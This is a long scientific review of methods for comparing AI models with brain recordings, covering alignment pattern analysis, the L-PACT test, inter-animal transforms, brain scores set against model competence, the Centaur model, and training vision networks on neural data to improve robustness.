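### A region's pattern of similarity to other regions

Höfling and colleagues therefore added a test they call alignment pattern analysis. A brain area resembles some areas more than others, and they require a model of that area to reproduce the whole pattern. Let $\phi$ be the activity used as the predictor, either a layer of a model or one region of a person's brain, and let $\psi^1, \dots, \psi^N$ be the $N$ regions of another person's brain. With a similarity measure $M$, the alignment pattern is the list

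$$\alpha(\phi) = \big[\,M(\phi, \psi^1),\; M(\phi, \psi^2),\; \dots,\; M(\phi, \psi^N)\,\big] .$$

The researchers then correlate the model's list with the list for the corresponding brain region:

$$\text{pattern similarity} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\alpha(\phi_{\text{model}}),\; \alpha(\phi_{\text{brain}})\big) .$$

Suppose one person's V1 has similarities of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 to V1, V2, V4 and a motion area in another person. Model A scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same four areas, and model B scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. An ordinary ranking for V1 ties the models at 0.5. Pattern similarity, the correlation between a model's four scores and the four brain similarities, is 1 for model A and −0.32 for model B, because B resembles all four areas about equally. The correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so Höfling and colleagues also require a good ordinary score.

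The patterns are stable enough to serve as a reference. With RSA, the correlation between one person's patterns and the average of other people's ranged from 0.68 to 0.91, depending on the region. In six regions, the patterns also matched the density of nerve-fibre connections better than chance. That density was estimated from scans of 1,065 other people.

Every model fell short of the brain-to-brain level of pattern similarity. The V-JEPA models, which led the ordinary ranking, had low pattern similarity for most regions. For most regions, few models were tied for best on both tests, and the V-JEPA models usually weren't among them. With linear regression, V-JEPA predicted V1 and much later visual areas about equally well, as model B does in the example.

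This is better evidence against V-JEPA as a model of particular regions than any difference in ordinary scores, but it is not conclusive. The researchers chose each model's layer by its ordinary score, and another layer might have a better pattern. Each pattern has only 19 entries, many for neighbouring areas that behave alike. A model also survives if it merely ties with the best available model, so a surviving model may not match the brain's pattern well.

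### L-PACT: a stricter test for language models

In May 2026, Jia combined several of these ideas in a test for language models called L-PACT (Language Predictive, Alignment-pattern, Causal and Turing-bounded Test). A model has to pass four gates:

1. **Prediction.** Its features must predict new recordings better than simple nuisance features do, and better than every one of a set of severe controls.
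2. **Relations.** Its pattern of similarity across recording sites must match the brain's pattern better than any control's pattern does.
3. **Mechanism stripping.** Removing one kind of information from the features, such as surprisal or sentence boundaries, must harm the prediction of matching brain signals more than the prediction of others.
4. **Reliability.** Its advantage over the controls must reach a set fraction of the similarity between brain recordings.

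The severe controls are altered or artificial features. Some are random numbers with the same dimensions as the model's features, or with the same tendency to change slowly over time. Others use the model's activity after shifting it in time, shuffling the words, reversing the context or swapping the layer labels. The final decision multiplies the four gates $g_1$ to $g_4$ by an indicator for surviving the controls, $c$, and one for replication, $\rho$. Each is either 0 or 1:

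$$G = g_1 \, g_2 \, g_3 \, g_4 \, c \, \rho .$$

One failure therefore makes the result 0, however well the model does elsewhere.

Jia tested six small language models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, on two sets of recordings from electrodes inside the skull and one set of MEG recordings. The analysis produced 146 final results, each for one combination of model, dataset, brain region, time window and type of information. None passed any gate, and Jia classified all 146 as explained by the controls. Looser rules would have given many apparent successes. For example, 196 of 414 prediction results beat the nuisance features, and 1,224 of 2,304 relational results were positive before comparison with the controls.

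A result this negative could mean the test can't detect anything, so Jia ran positive controls. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four gates. In Brain Treebank, one of the electrode datasets, patterns from one recording session passed the relational gate when compared with those from another. Jia could also detect simple responses to the start of a word or the loudness of speech in some of the data.

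These controls offer limited reassurance. Brain Treebank brain patterns passed the relational gate, but all the model results for that gate came from the MEG dataset, which had no such control. In the other electrode dataset, Podcast ECoG, one person's brain patterns failed the gate in all nine summaries when compared with another person's. The check for basic responses to words also found none in those recordings, so we can learn very little from a language model's failure on them. No real brain recording has passed all four gates, so L-PACT doesn't meet the standard Feather and colleagues had in mind, under which a model must do as well as another brain.

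The test is also very strict, because the model has to beat the best of many controls, and the highest of many scores is inflated by chance. Some controls, such as a different layer of GPT-2, also contain real language information. When Jia replaced the best control with the average of the top three, 25 prediction results and 435 relational results passed their comparisons, though still none passed the whole test. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can absorb genuine language-related signal and that the rule gives up sensitivity to make a positive result easier to interpret.

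The evidence is also thin. The 146 results are far from independent, since 134 come from the MEG dataset. After all the requirements for matching data were applied, each dataset contributed only one independent unit to the model comparisons, which is too few to estimate how much the results vary between people. The models also predicted the recordings poorly to begin with, with only 35 of 138 raw correlations above zero. Goldstein and colleagues had found clear links between GPT-2 and ECoG recordings of people listening to a podcast, so part of the failure may lie in Jia's processed data. Jia rightly presents the result as a limit on what these data can support, not as a verdict on all language models. L-PACT is more useful as a list of what a strong claim would need than as evidence that language models and brains have nothing in common.

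### Inter-animal transforms

All these tests need a similarity measure, and different measures can rank the same models differently. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose basing the measure on comparisons between brains. They look for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one individual's activity from another's as accurately as possible, then apply the same set of mappings to models.

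Matching neurons one to one would be too strict, since the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ between people by up to a factor of two. A very flexible mapping would make different brain areas look alike. To capture both problems, Thobani and colleagues compare $a$, the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different individuals, with $b$, the average dissimilarity between different areas:

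$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

Suppose a strict measure gives $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, so $s$ is 0.11. The measure separates areas badly because it scores the same area in two individuals as very different. A suitable measure might give $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, so $s$ is 0.75. A more flexible measure might lower both values, to $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.4$, and $s$ would drop to 0.63.

The researchers first tried this on simulated animals, which were copies of one vision network trained from different random starting points. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a nonlinear function $f$, here $f(z) = \log(1+e^z)$. The weighted sums in two networks were related almost linearly, but the outputs of $f$ were not. Plain regression on the outputs therefore made the networks look more different than they were. Undoing the function, fitting a linear map $W$ and reapplying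 the function solved the problem:

$$\hat{y} = f\big(W f^{-1}(x)\big) .$$

This mapping predicted nearly as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million images, and it separated the layers better. An approximate version also gave the best predictions from one mouse's brain to another's, across 31 mice. In human fMRI it was no better than ridge regression, perhaps because each voxel blends the activity of many neurons.

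Two brains can each predict the other, so Thobani and colleagues require the same of a model and a brain. Most brain scores only measure how well the model predicts the brain. Predicting the model from the brain penalises the model for features the brain lacks, so it tests whether capable models score well merely because they have a rich set of features.

One family of vision networks has units arranged on a simulated sheet of cortex. Predicting brain responses from these networks barely distinguished them from networks without this layout, but predicting the networks' responses from the brain separated them much more and favoured those with a moderate pressure for neighbouring units to respond alike. However, a bigger gap between models doesn't prove that the higher-scoring model is the more accurate one. Recordings also miss most neurons, so they may fail to predict a feature that the brain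 does contain. Thobani and colleagues list this among the problems they still have to study.

### What a model would show by passing

Using the similarity between brains as the reference does not remove the influence of surface features. Two people who read the same passage both respond to the length of its sentences, which makes their brain responses more similar, and a model can match that part of the similarity without understanding the passage. Something similar happened with GPT2-xl, whose near-perfect score in 2021 was measured against a ceiling estimated from other people's brains. A model that passes the NeuroAI Turing Test therefore still needs the controls for simple features.

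The test from Feather and colleagues compares patterns of activity, and networks with similar activity can compute different things, so their claim that it captures similarity at the level of algorithms is too strong. Alignment patterns and two-way prediction make an accidental match less likely, because a model has to get more right at once, but they still establish only a closer match between representations. Even L-PACT's mechanism stripping can't show what the language model itself uses, because it removes information only after the model has run, from the features that the regression receives.

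A model's failure on a test is more informative than a pass, as long as real brains pass the same test on the same data. V-JEPA's failure on alignment patterns meets that condition, but most of L-PACT's failures don't.

Researchers could find out whether any of these tests detects shared computation by running them on networks whose workings they already know. Thobani and colleagues come closest to this with their simulated animals, but those networks all have the same design and training. A harder case would use networks that solve one task in different ways. A good test should pass only those that solve it the same way as the reference network.

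## Brain scores set beside behaviour and competence

If a higher brain score means that a model works more like a person, models with higher scores should also behave more like people. Researchers can test this by measuring brain scores, behaviour and ability on the same models. They need to measure behaviour and ability separately, because a model that never makes mistakes can't reproduce the mistakes people make.

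### Formal and functional competence

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tracked how brain scores changed as language models were trained. They used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each saved at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers distinguish formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules of a language, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language to deal with the world, which also takes knowledge and reasoning. The researchers tested formal competence with two collections of grammar tasks, and functional competence with six sets of questions about science, physical common sense and social situations.

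The brain scores came from five sets of recordings, with whole topics or stories held out. The regression used only 128 units from each model, chosen because they responded more strongly to sentences than to a control such as lists of nonwords. Large models therefore contributed no more features than small ones.

Brain scores stayed at the level of an untrained model for the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and levelled off by about 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through training. Formal competence levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving. Across the saved versions, formal competence predicted the brain score significantly better than functional competence did. SmolLM2-360M, a model from another family, had an average brain score of 0.50 after 250 billion tokens and 0.54 after 4 trillion.

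AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that formal competence "actively drives" the match early in training. That claim is too strong, because any two measures that rise early and then flatten will correlate. During those first few billion tokens, the models also learn which words have similar meanings, and in the control analyses of the passage dataset, word meanings explained more of the match than grammar did.

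The plateau is better evidence that brain scores don't simply reflect general competence, because whatever these models learned about the world after the first 8 billion tokens added almost nothing to their scores.

The averages combine very different scores from different datasets. SmolLM2's final average of 0.54 includes 1.05 on the short passages and 0.05 on a set of spoken stories. Each score is relative to how well other people's recordings predict the same brain. For the passages, that reference is a correlation of only about 0.09 in one experiment and 0.14 in the other.

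### Models that predict words better than people

The same study used the reading times from the 2021 ranking of 43 language models to test whether people read more slowly at words a model predicts poorly.

Up to about 2 billion training tokens, versions of a model with higher brain scores also predicted the next word better and matched reading times better. After that, both relationships faded. In the larger models, the relationship between brain scores and reading times became negative late in training.

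AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the models had by then become better than people at predicting words, a claim for which they rely on earlier work. A model trained on billions of words can predict a rare phrase that makes a human reader pause, so the words that are hard for the model to predict no longer match those that are hard for people to read.

The correlation also fades for a statistical reason. Once brain scores level off, they vary little apart from noise, so nothing can correlate with them strongly. Even so, the result means we can't assume that brain scores and fit to reading times will rise together in stronger models, as they did in the 2021 ranking.

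### What a perfect match to the language network would leave out

Most of these scores concern the language network, a group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, that respond strongly to sentences but little to arithmetic or music. People with brain damage confined to these areas can lose much of their language and still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what someone else is thinking.

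Much of human reasoning therefore seems to happen outside the language network. Suppose two models perfectly predict the language network's activity while people read a logic puzzle, but only one of the models can solve it. Their scores would be the same, because the score depends on how they represent the puzzle's sentences. A perfect score would be impressive evidence that a model and the brain share information about language, but it would provide very little evidence about the model's reasoning.

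The obvious remedy is to compare models with brain areas that are active during reasoning, such as the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult problems. AlKhamissi and colleagues explain that existing public recordings are poorly suited to this because listening to a story doesn't reliably engage these areas. As a result, people's responses differ widely and the reference score is low.

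Experiments that do engage these areas often compare a block of hard arithmetic with a block of easy arithmetic. This gives one measurement per condition, but fitting an encoding model requires one per problem. The researchers expect that, with suitable recordings, a model's match to these areas would track its functional competence more closely than its formal competence.

### Size, knowledge and instruction tuning

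Comparisons between finished models seem to give a different result. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) tested 25 language models with 77 million to 33 billion parameters. Seventeen had been instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further on examples of instructions and good responses.

Instruction tuning raised brain scores by an average of 6.2%, but it generally did not improve the match to human reading times, which stayed the same or got worse for half of the models. One model trained on the same examples without the instructions also had a higher brain score, but the increase was smaller, so part of the benefit came from the additional text.

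Across the models, brain scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithm of model size and 0.81 with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The correlation with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, was 0.38 and not significant. Aw and colleagues concluded that world knowledge is a key factor in how well models match brain recordings.

This appears to contradict the finding that functional competence matters less. The number of features probably explains the difference. Aw and colleagues used whole layers, which have more features in larger models. When AlKhamissi and colleagues took 128 units from every model, the average brain score was lower at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Larger models also have more knowledge, so if wider layers raise brain scores, those scores would correlate with knowledge too.

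Width can't explain the effect of instruction tuning, because a tuned model is as wide as the original. But the effect is small, with the brain score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model rising from 0.220 to 0.229. Also, in two of the three datasets, the passages and the stories, sentence position, word rate and similar features explain most of GPT2-xl's match to the brain recordings.

Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, proposed using similarity to the brain to evaluate language models. They used RSA to compare 23 models with fMRI recordings of five people. Similarity rose with model size, from 0.221 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 to 0.257 for the 70-billion version. It also rose with MMLU scores and with people's ratings of the models' answers.

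Most of the tuned models scored higher than their originals. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 chat model reached 0.269, more than the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. Ren and colleagues call this tuning "alignment training", meaning training that makes a model follow human intentions and values. They take the higher scores as a sign that it also brings models closer to the brain.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers chose 1,000 voxels at random from each person's brain, so many probably lay outside the language network. They did not test how much sentence length or other surface features could explain. Their material included 180 single words as well as 627 sentences, and a model can distinguish words from sentences without understanding them.

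Their argument that the quality of tuning data matters more than the quantity also depends on the layer. Tuning Mistral-7B on a large, unfiltered set of conversations lowered its similarity slightly, from 0.253 to 0.248, but in the middle layer it raised similarity from 0.233 to 0.256.

Even if the correlation between brain scores and benchmark scores is real, it doesn't make the brain score a good test of capability, since the benchmarks measure capability directly. A brain score is useful only if we can learn something from it that we can't learn from the benchmarks.

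### Vision models that outgrow the brain

In vision, researchers can train hundreds of models themselves and vary one thing at a time. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks to classify images, varying the design, the number of parameters and the number of training images. They compared each network with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT in monkeys, and compared its pattern of errors on 240 images with that of primates to see whether both confuse the same objects.

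The two kinds of similarity grew at different rates. With $C$ as the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the best-fitting curves were

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} .$$

According to these curves, going from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations raises the behavioural score from 0.30 to 0.47, but the neural score only from 0.39 to 0.44. The neural curve never exceeds 0.48. The behavioural curve approaches a perfect 1, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested.

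The plateau does not seem to depend on the type of network. Convolutional networks had higher neural scores than transformers when training data were scarce, but with enough data they all reached about the same level. Training without labels gave the same pattern. Adding images raised scores more than adding parameters did, and scale improved scores more for IT than for V1.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that the best vision models have become worse models of the brain. On Brain-Score, the match to inferior temporal cortex (IT) improved with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object recognition test, up to about 70% accuracy. Models at that level explained about half of the variance in the recordings, and the match declined among more accurate models.

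The researchers found the same reversal in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. They tested hundreds of networks from a public library, about 30% of which recognised objects as accurately as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019 did.

Their third comparison concerned behaviour. People marked the parts of an image they considered most useful for recognising the object, and the researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The network with the closest match captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched them much less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

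Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau in the neural score where Linsley and colleagues found a decline, but they studied different networks. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own, mainly on two standard image collections, while Linsley and colleagues tested existing ones, including some trained on internet-scale data. Linsley and colleagues also drew their trend lines through the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, not the typical ones. The plateau is the safer conclusion, and a decline may set in only with the most accurate networks.

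The groups also disagree about whether behaviour becomes more human-like, but they measured different behaviour. A network can confuse the same objects as a person while relying on different parts of the image. Maps of those parts bear more directly on whether the network and the person share a computation than patterns of confusion do, because the maps concern how the network reaches its answer.

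Both studies undermine the claim that better performance leads to a better match with the brain, which was the first step in the case for shared computation. That claim held for the networks of 2014 but fails for the most accurate ones today. However, a brain score that stops rising while accuracy keeps improving can't be measuring accuracy alone.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

Centaur is an ambitious attempt to connect behaviour with brain activity in a language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice. The training changed only an adapter equal in size to 0.15% of the model's parameters.

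For people whose data were not used in training, Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices they actually made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported average log-likelihoods.) Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

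Binz and colleagues then asked whether training on choices had also made the model's internal activity more like the brain's. They compared Centaur and Llama on two sets of fMRI recordings.

In one study, 94 people had their brain activity recorded while they played the two-step task. A player makes a first choice that usually leads to a particular place, then a second choice that may bring a reward. Centaur's activity predicted the recordings better than Llama's in every layer tested. These recordings cover the whole brain while people make decisions, so they include part of what recordings of the language network alone leave out.

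However, Centaur had been trained on other people's choices in the same game. Its training data included a version about spaceships, while the people in the scanner played one about magic carpets or one with abstract symbols. This training probably made Centaur represent choices and rewards more strongly, and the brain responds to both. That would improve the match with brain activity without making how the model makes decisions any more human.

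The other recordings came from five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, a task unrelated to the training. Pooled over layers, Centaur's correlation with the language network was only 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant in any single layer. Binz and colleagues present this mainly as a check that training on choices had not damaged the existing match. The result is good evidence for that, but not that the training made the model more brain-like in general.

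### The dispute over Centaur

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) accuses Centaur's creators of an "ascription fallacy", or treating human-level behaviour as evidence of human-like mechanisms. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so its agreement with them mainly shows that the training worked. The same is true of the brain score of a brain-tuned model.

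In experiments on the two-step task, other language models predicted behaviour nearly as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not significant. These models were given information about the task's structure but were not trained on human choices. Models without such training could also reach high similarity to the fMRI recordings.

The fMRI result shows that a high brain score doesn't require a model of human decision-making. It does not refute the narrower claim by Binz and colleagues that training on choices improved Llama's score.

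People take longer to choose when they are less certain, and Binz and colleagues found that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions tracked people's reaction times better than the uncertainty in Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues also object to this result, because the uncertainty is calculated from the same choice probabilities that training had already fitted to people's choices. The result therefore adds little independent evidence about how long any mental process takes.

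Their argument about learning is less convincing. They give Centaur no credit for learning from feedback during the game, because its weights stay fixed. But the model receives the full history of choices and rewards, so it could keep a running estimate of each option's value in its internal activity. Researchers would need to examine that activity to find out whether the model does this.

Other critics question whether Centaur behaves like people. Musslick (2025) argues that a simulator has to reproduce the patterns that experiments find, and concludes that Centaur can't yet do this reliably. In Musslick's view, a simulator doesn't also have to explain the mind, just as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's,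 according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

The original paper partly answers the critics. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play several games by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In one, it earned about as many points as people did (54.1 versus 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In the two-step task, it reproduced the range of strategies found among people. They also concede part of the critics' point by saying that the model has yet to be turned into a theory of cognition.

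### Prediction or controlled experiments

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) had already argued more broadly that researchers rely too much on how well networks predict responses to natural stimuli, and should instead test them with controlled psychological experiments.

In ordinary photographs, many properties occur together. A cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network that recognises fur will give the same answer as a person who recognises shape, and may also predict that person's brain activity. A controlled experiment can separate shape from texture, for example by showing a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The network and the person then give different answers. More photographs would not reveal this difference if shape and texture matched in all of them.

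Malhotra and Bowers apply this reasoning to brain scores in their background swap. The 2022 article drew many commentaries, and Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues responded to them in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*.

Linsley and colleagues take the objection seriously, but they blame how researchers train deep networks more than the choice of deep networks as models. When they trained networks to classify images using the same parts that people use, the networks' decisions became more human-like and their match to IT improved significantly. This result supports keeping deep networks as models. It also supports Bowers's point about method, because the improvement came from asking which features people use rather than from seeking higher accuracy.

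Researchers can use brain scores, which can cover thousands of images, to choose which models to examine, and then run controlled experiments that vary one property to find out why a model scores well. Brain-Score's Gestalt benchmark is a step towards combining the two methods, although a good result on it still needs follow-up experiments.

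## Training vision models on neural recordings

When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify images using the same parts of each image that people use, the networks matched IT better. Other researchers train networks on the recordings themselves, so that the networks learn to recognise objects and to match the recorded activity at the same time.

A higher brain score after such training is weak evidence, because the network was trained to increase that score. Most of these studies therefore test for a benefit that wasn't a training goal, usually robustness. Noise or blur that people can easily see past can make a network misclassify a picture. Networks do even worse under an adversarial attack, in which an algorithm searches for a tiny change to the pixels, often invisible to people, that produces a wrong answer. If training on recordings protects a network against such changes,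 the network may have learned something useful from the brain.

### Adding recordings to the loss

The usual approach adds a term for the brain to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}} .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the brain term counts. The term itself comes in two versions.

The first turns RSA into a training signal. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, calculated the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between the brain's responses to images $i$ and $j$, and did the same for the network. The loss for that pair is

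$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}} = \big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{brain}}_{ij})\big]^2 .$$

The arctanh function stretches both ends of the similarity scale, so errors about very similar images add more to the loss. If the similarity between two images is 0.6 in the brain and 0.2 in the network, the loss is 0.24. If the values are 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is the same but the loss is 0.85.

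In the second version, the network has an extra output that predicts the recorded responses. Li and colleagues consider this a looser constraint, because a linear readout can compensate for many changes inside the network. Two networks could predict the same responses even if they differ in which images they represent as similar.

Classification error and prediction error have different units, which makes $\alpha$ hard to choose. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, let the training find the balance by minimising

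$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_1}{2\delta_1^2} + \frac{\mathcal{L}_2}{2\delta_2^2} + \log\delta_1 + \log\delta_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the error in predicting the recordings, $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the classification error, and the network learns $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ along with its weights. For a given $\mathcal{L}_1$, the best choice is $\delta_1^2 = \mathcal{L}_1$, which turns the first part of the loss into $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \mathcal{L}_1$. Halving one error is then worth as much as halving the other, whatever their units.

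### What mismatched recordings separate

An additional loss term can make a network more robust even if the term carries no useful information about brains. Training for a second objective stops the network from fitting its training images as closely, so it may rely less on fragile details. This is an example of regularisation, which means using constraints or disturbances during training to help a network handle new data.

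Training a control model on recordings paired with the wrong images measures how much of the benefit comes from regularisation. If correctly paired recordings help more, the extra benefit depends on how the brain responds to particular images.

Li and colleagues ran this control in their first experiment. They recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice and used the responses to 5,000 images as an extra training signal while ResNet18, a standard network, learned to classify small grey pictures. With the strongest random noise added to the pictures, the network classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for a network trained without brain data.

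For adversarial attacks, they measured the smallest change to the pixels that fooled the network, so higher numbers mean a more robust network. When they limited the change to any single pixel, the median was 0.0025 without brain data, 0.0030 with a shuffled similarity table and 0.0034 with the real one, so the shuffled table produced more than half of the gain. When they measured the overall size of the change, the three medians were 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13, so the shuffled table produced half of the gain.

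The gain was also small compared with the gain from adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The best adversarially trained network scored 0.029 on the single-pixel measure, more than eight times the result with mouse data, but it was specialised for that type of attack and did worse on others.

Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses, then calculated the "real" similarity table from its predictions. Using the raw recordings instead did not give the same boost. The researchers attribute this to noise, which is plausible because the mice saw most images only once. But the predictions also reflect the small network's design, which could account for some of their advantage over raw recordings.

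### Monkey V1 and IT

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, used recordings of 392 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques shown 270 photographs. They trained CORnet-Z, a small network with layers named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, to classify images into 100 categories. During the first 10 of 100 passes through the training images, they also trained its V1 layer to reproduce the similarities between the monkeys' neural responses to different photographs.

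The monkey data modestly improved accuracy across several network designs and training methods, but shuffled V1 data worked nearly as well. The researchers had also hoped for more sensible mistakes, such as confusing a mouse with a hamster rather than a skyscraper. The share of errors within the right broad group rose from 22.8% to 23.9% with both the real and the shuffled data.

Federer and colleagues ran two further controls that suggest why, replacing the neurons' responses with random numbers. Numbers with the mean and standard deviation of the V1 data (0.495 and 0.582) raised the share of sensible errors to 23.7%, while numbers with the same standard deviation but a mean of 5 left it at 22.6%.

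For random responses with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine similarity between any two images is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.42 for the first kind and 0.99 for the second. The first target therefore trains the network to keep images moderately distinct, and the second trains it to respond almost identically to all of them. Neither contains any information about which images are alike. Much of the benefit may come from spreading out the network's activity, and the activity in the V1 layer did become more varied as the brain term gained weight. The spread can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell again when the weight was high.

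Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, got a clearer result with a network that had an additional output for predicting neural responses. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques and trained the network, VGG-19, to classify images and predict the neurons' responses. In their main experiment, like Li and colleagues, they replaced the raw recordings with predictions from a separate network trained on them. They then tested VGG-19 on 14 kinds of image distortion, such as noise, blur and fog, that it had not seen during training.

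On distorted images, the network trained on real neural responses averaged 118% of the accuracy of a network trained only to classify. With shuffled responses, the average was 98%. The network trained on real responses improved on 9 of the 14 distortions, but not on weather effects such as fog. Its accuracy on undistorted images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%.

Even here, shuffled data may have had a small regularising effect. Training on them lowered accuracy on undistorted images to 44.7%, about 91% of the original network's accuracy, but lowered accuracy on distorted images only to 98% of the original's. Relative to its accuracy on undistorted images, the network trained on shuffled data was therefore slightly more robust than the original, though much less robust than the network trained on real data.

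Safarani and colleagues also tested the method with an artificial network trained on distorted images in place of the monkeys' neural recordings. Using only clean images, they trained a second network to predict responses derived from the first, and it too became robust. The method can evidently transfer robustness from an artificial network as well as from a brain.

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) moved from V1 to IT. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes how Dapello's group used centred kernel alignment to match the later stages of CORnet-S, a deeper relative of CORnet-Z, to recordings from macaque IT. The trained network matched IT better, even for animals and images left out of the training. It also resisted adversarial attacks better and came closer to human behaviour on several benchmarks, including in its pattern of errors.

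The behavioural result is the most interesting of these, because robust networks can still make different errors from people, as studies cited in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found. The results for IT depend on the set-up. When Federer and colleagues tried IT and V4 recordings, accuracy fell, possibly because they had not found the right weight for the brain term. They started with random network weights, whereas Dapello and colleagues started with a network already trained to recognise objects using the large ImageNet collection.

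### EEG from ten people

Recordings from inside the brain are expensive, so Guo and colleagues tested whether human EEG would work instead. Their data came from ten people who had each seen 16,540 photographs four times, with ten photographs from each of 1,654 categories. They started with a pretrained ImageNet model, ResNet50, which is a larger relative of ResNet18. They added an output to predict the voltage at 17 electrodes over the back of the head at 100 time points, or 1,700 numbers per photograph. They trained the model on nine photographs from each category and tested it with adversarial attacks on the tenth.

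They tried 24 designs for this output. Some used ordinary layers, while others used recurrent, attention or transformer layers. The designs also differed in which of ResNet50's four main blocks supplied the input. They trained each design separately for each of 10 people, from three random starts, which made 24 × 10 × 3 = 720 networks.

The table shows four of the designs. The gain is the network's accuracy under attack minus that of a ResNet50 trained only to classify, averaged over a range of strong attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, with a limit on either the overall change or the change to any single pixel. The Carlini & Wagner attack searches for the smallest overall change that makes the network misclassify the image.

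| EEG output | Correlation with EEG | Gain, PGD (overall limit) | Gain, PGD (per-pixel limit) | Gain, Carlini & Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers, block 4 | 0.264 | 1.9 points | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Ordinary layers, all four blocks joined | 0.290 | 5.0 points | 2.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Ordinary layers, blocks 3 and 4 joined | 0.296 | 8.0 points | 4.4 points | 7.6 points |
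| Recurrent layers, blocks 3 and 4 averaged | 0.302 | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | 4.0 points |

Networks that predicted EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 for the three attacks. The link was strongest for EEG recorded 90 to 140 milliseconds after a photograph appeared. A figure caption labels the same values $R^2$, which would mean that EEG prediction accounts for 53% to 61% of the differences in robustness gains. If they are ordinary correlations, it accounts for 28% to 37%.

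These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers tried several time windows and kept the one with the strongest correlation, which tends to inflate the result. The designs also differ in ways other than how well they predict EEG: taking input from blocks 3 and 4 could improve the prediction and, separately, change how strongly the EEG loss reshapes the earlier parts of the network. Comparing networks of a single design across people and random initializations would avoid this second problem.

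Guo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled EEG and on two kinds of random numbers. All three made the network somewhat more robust, but real EEG gave the largest gain. The comparison uses their most robust design, which they picked for its results with real EEG, so real EEG's lead is probably partly due to chance. They acknowledge that the gains are modest and say that the benefit of shuffled data "deserves future scientific inquiry in its own right".

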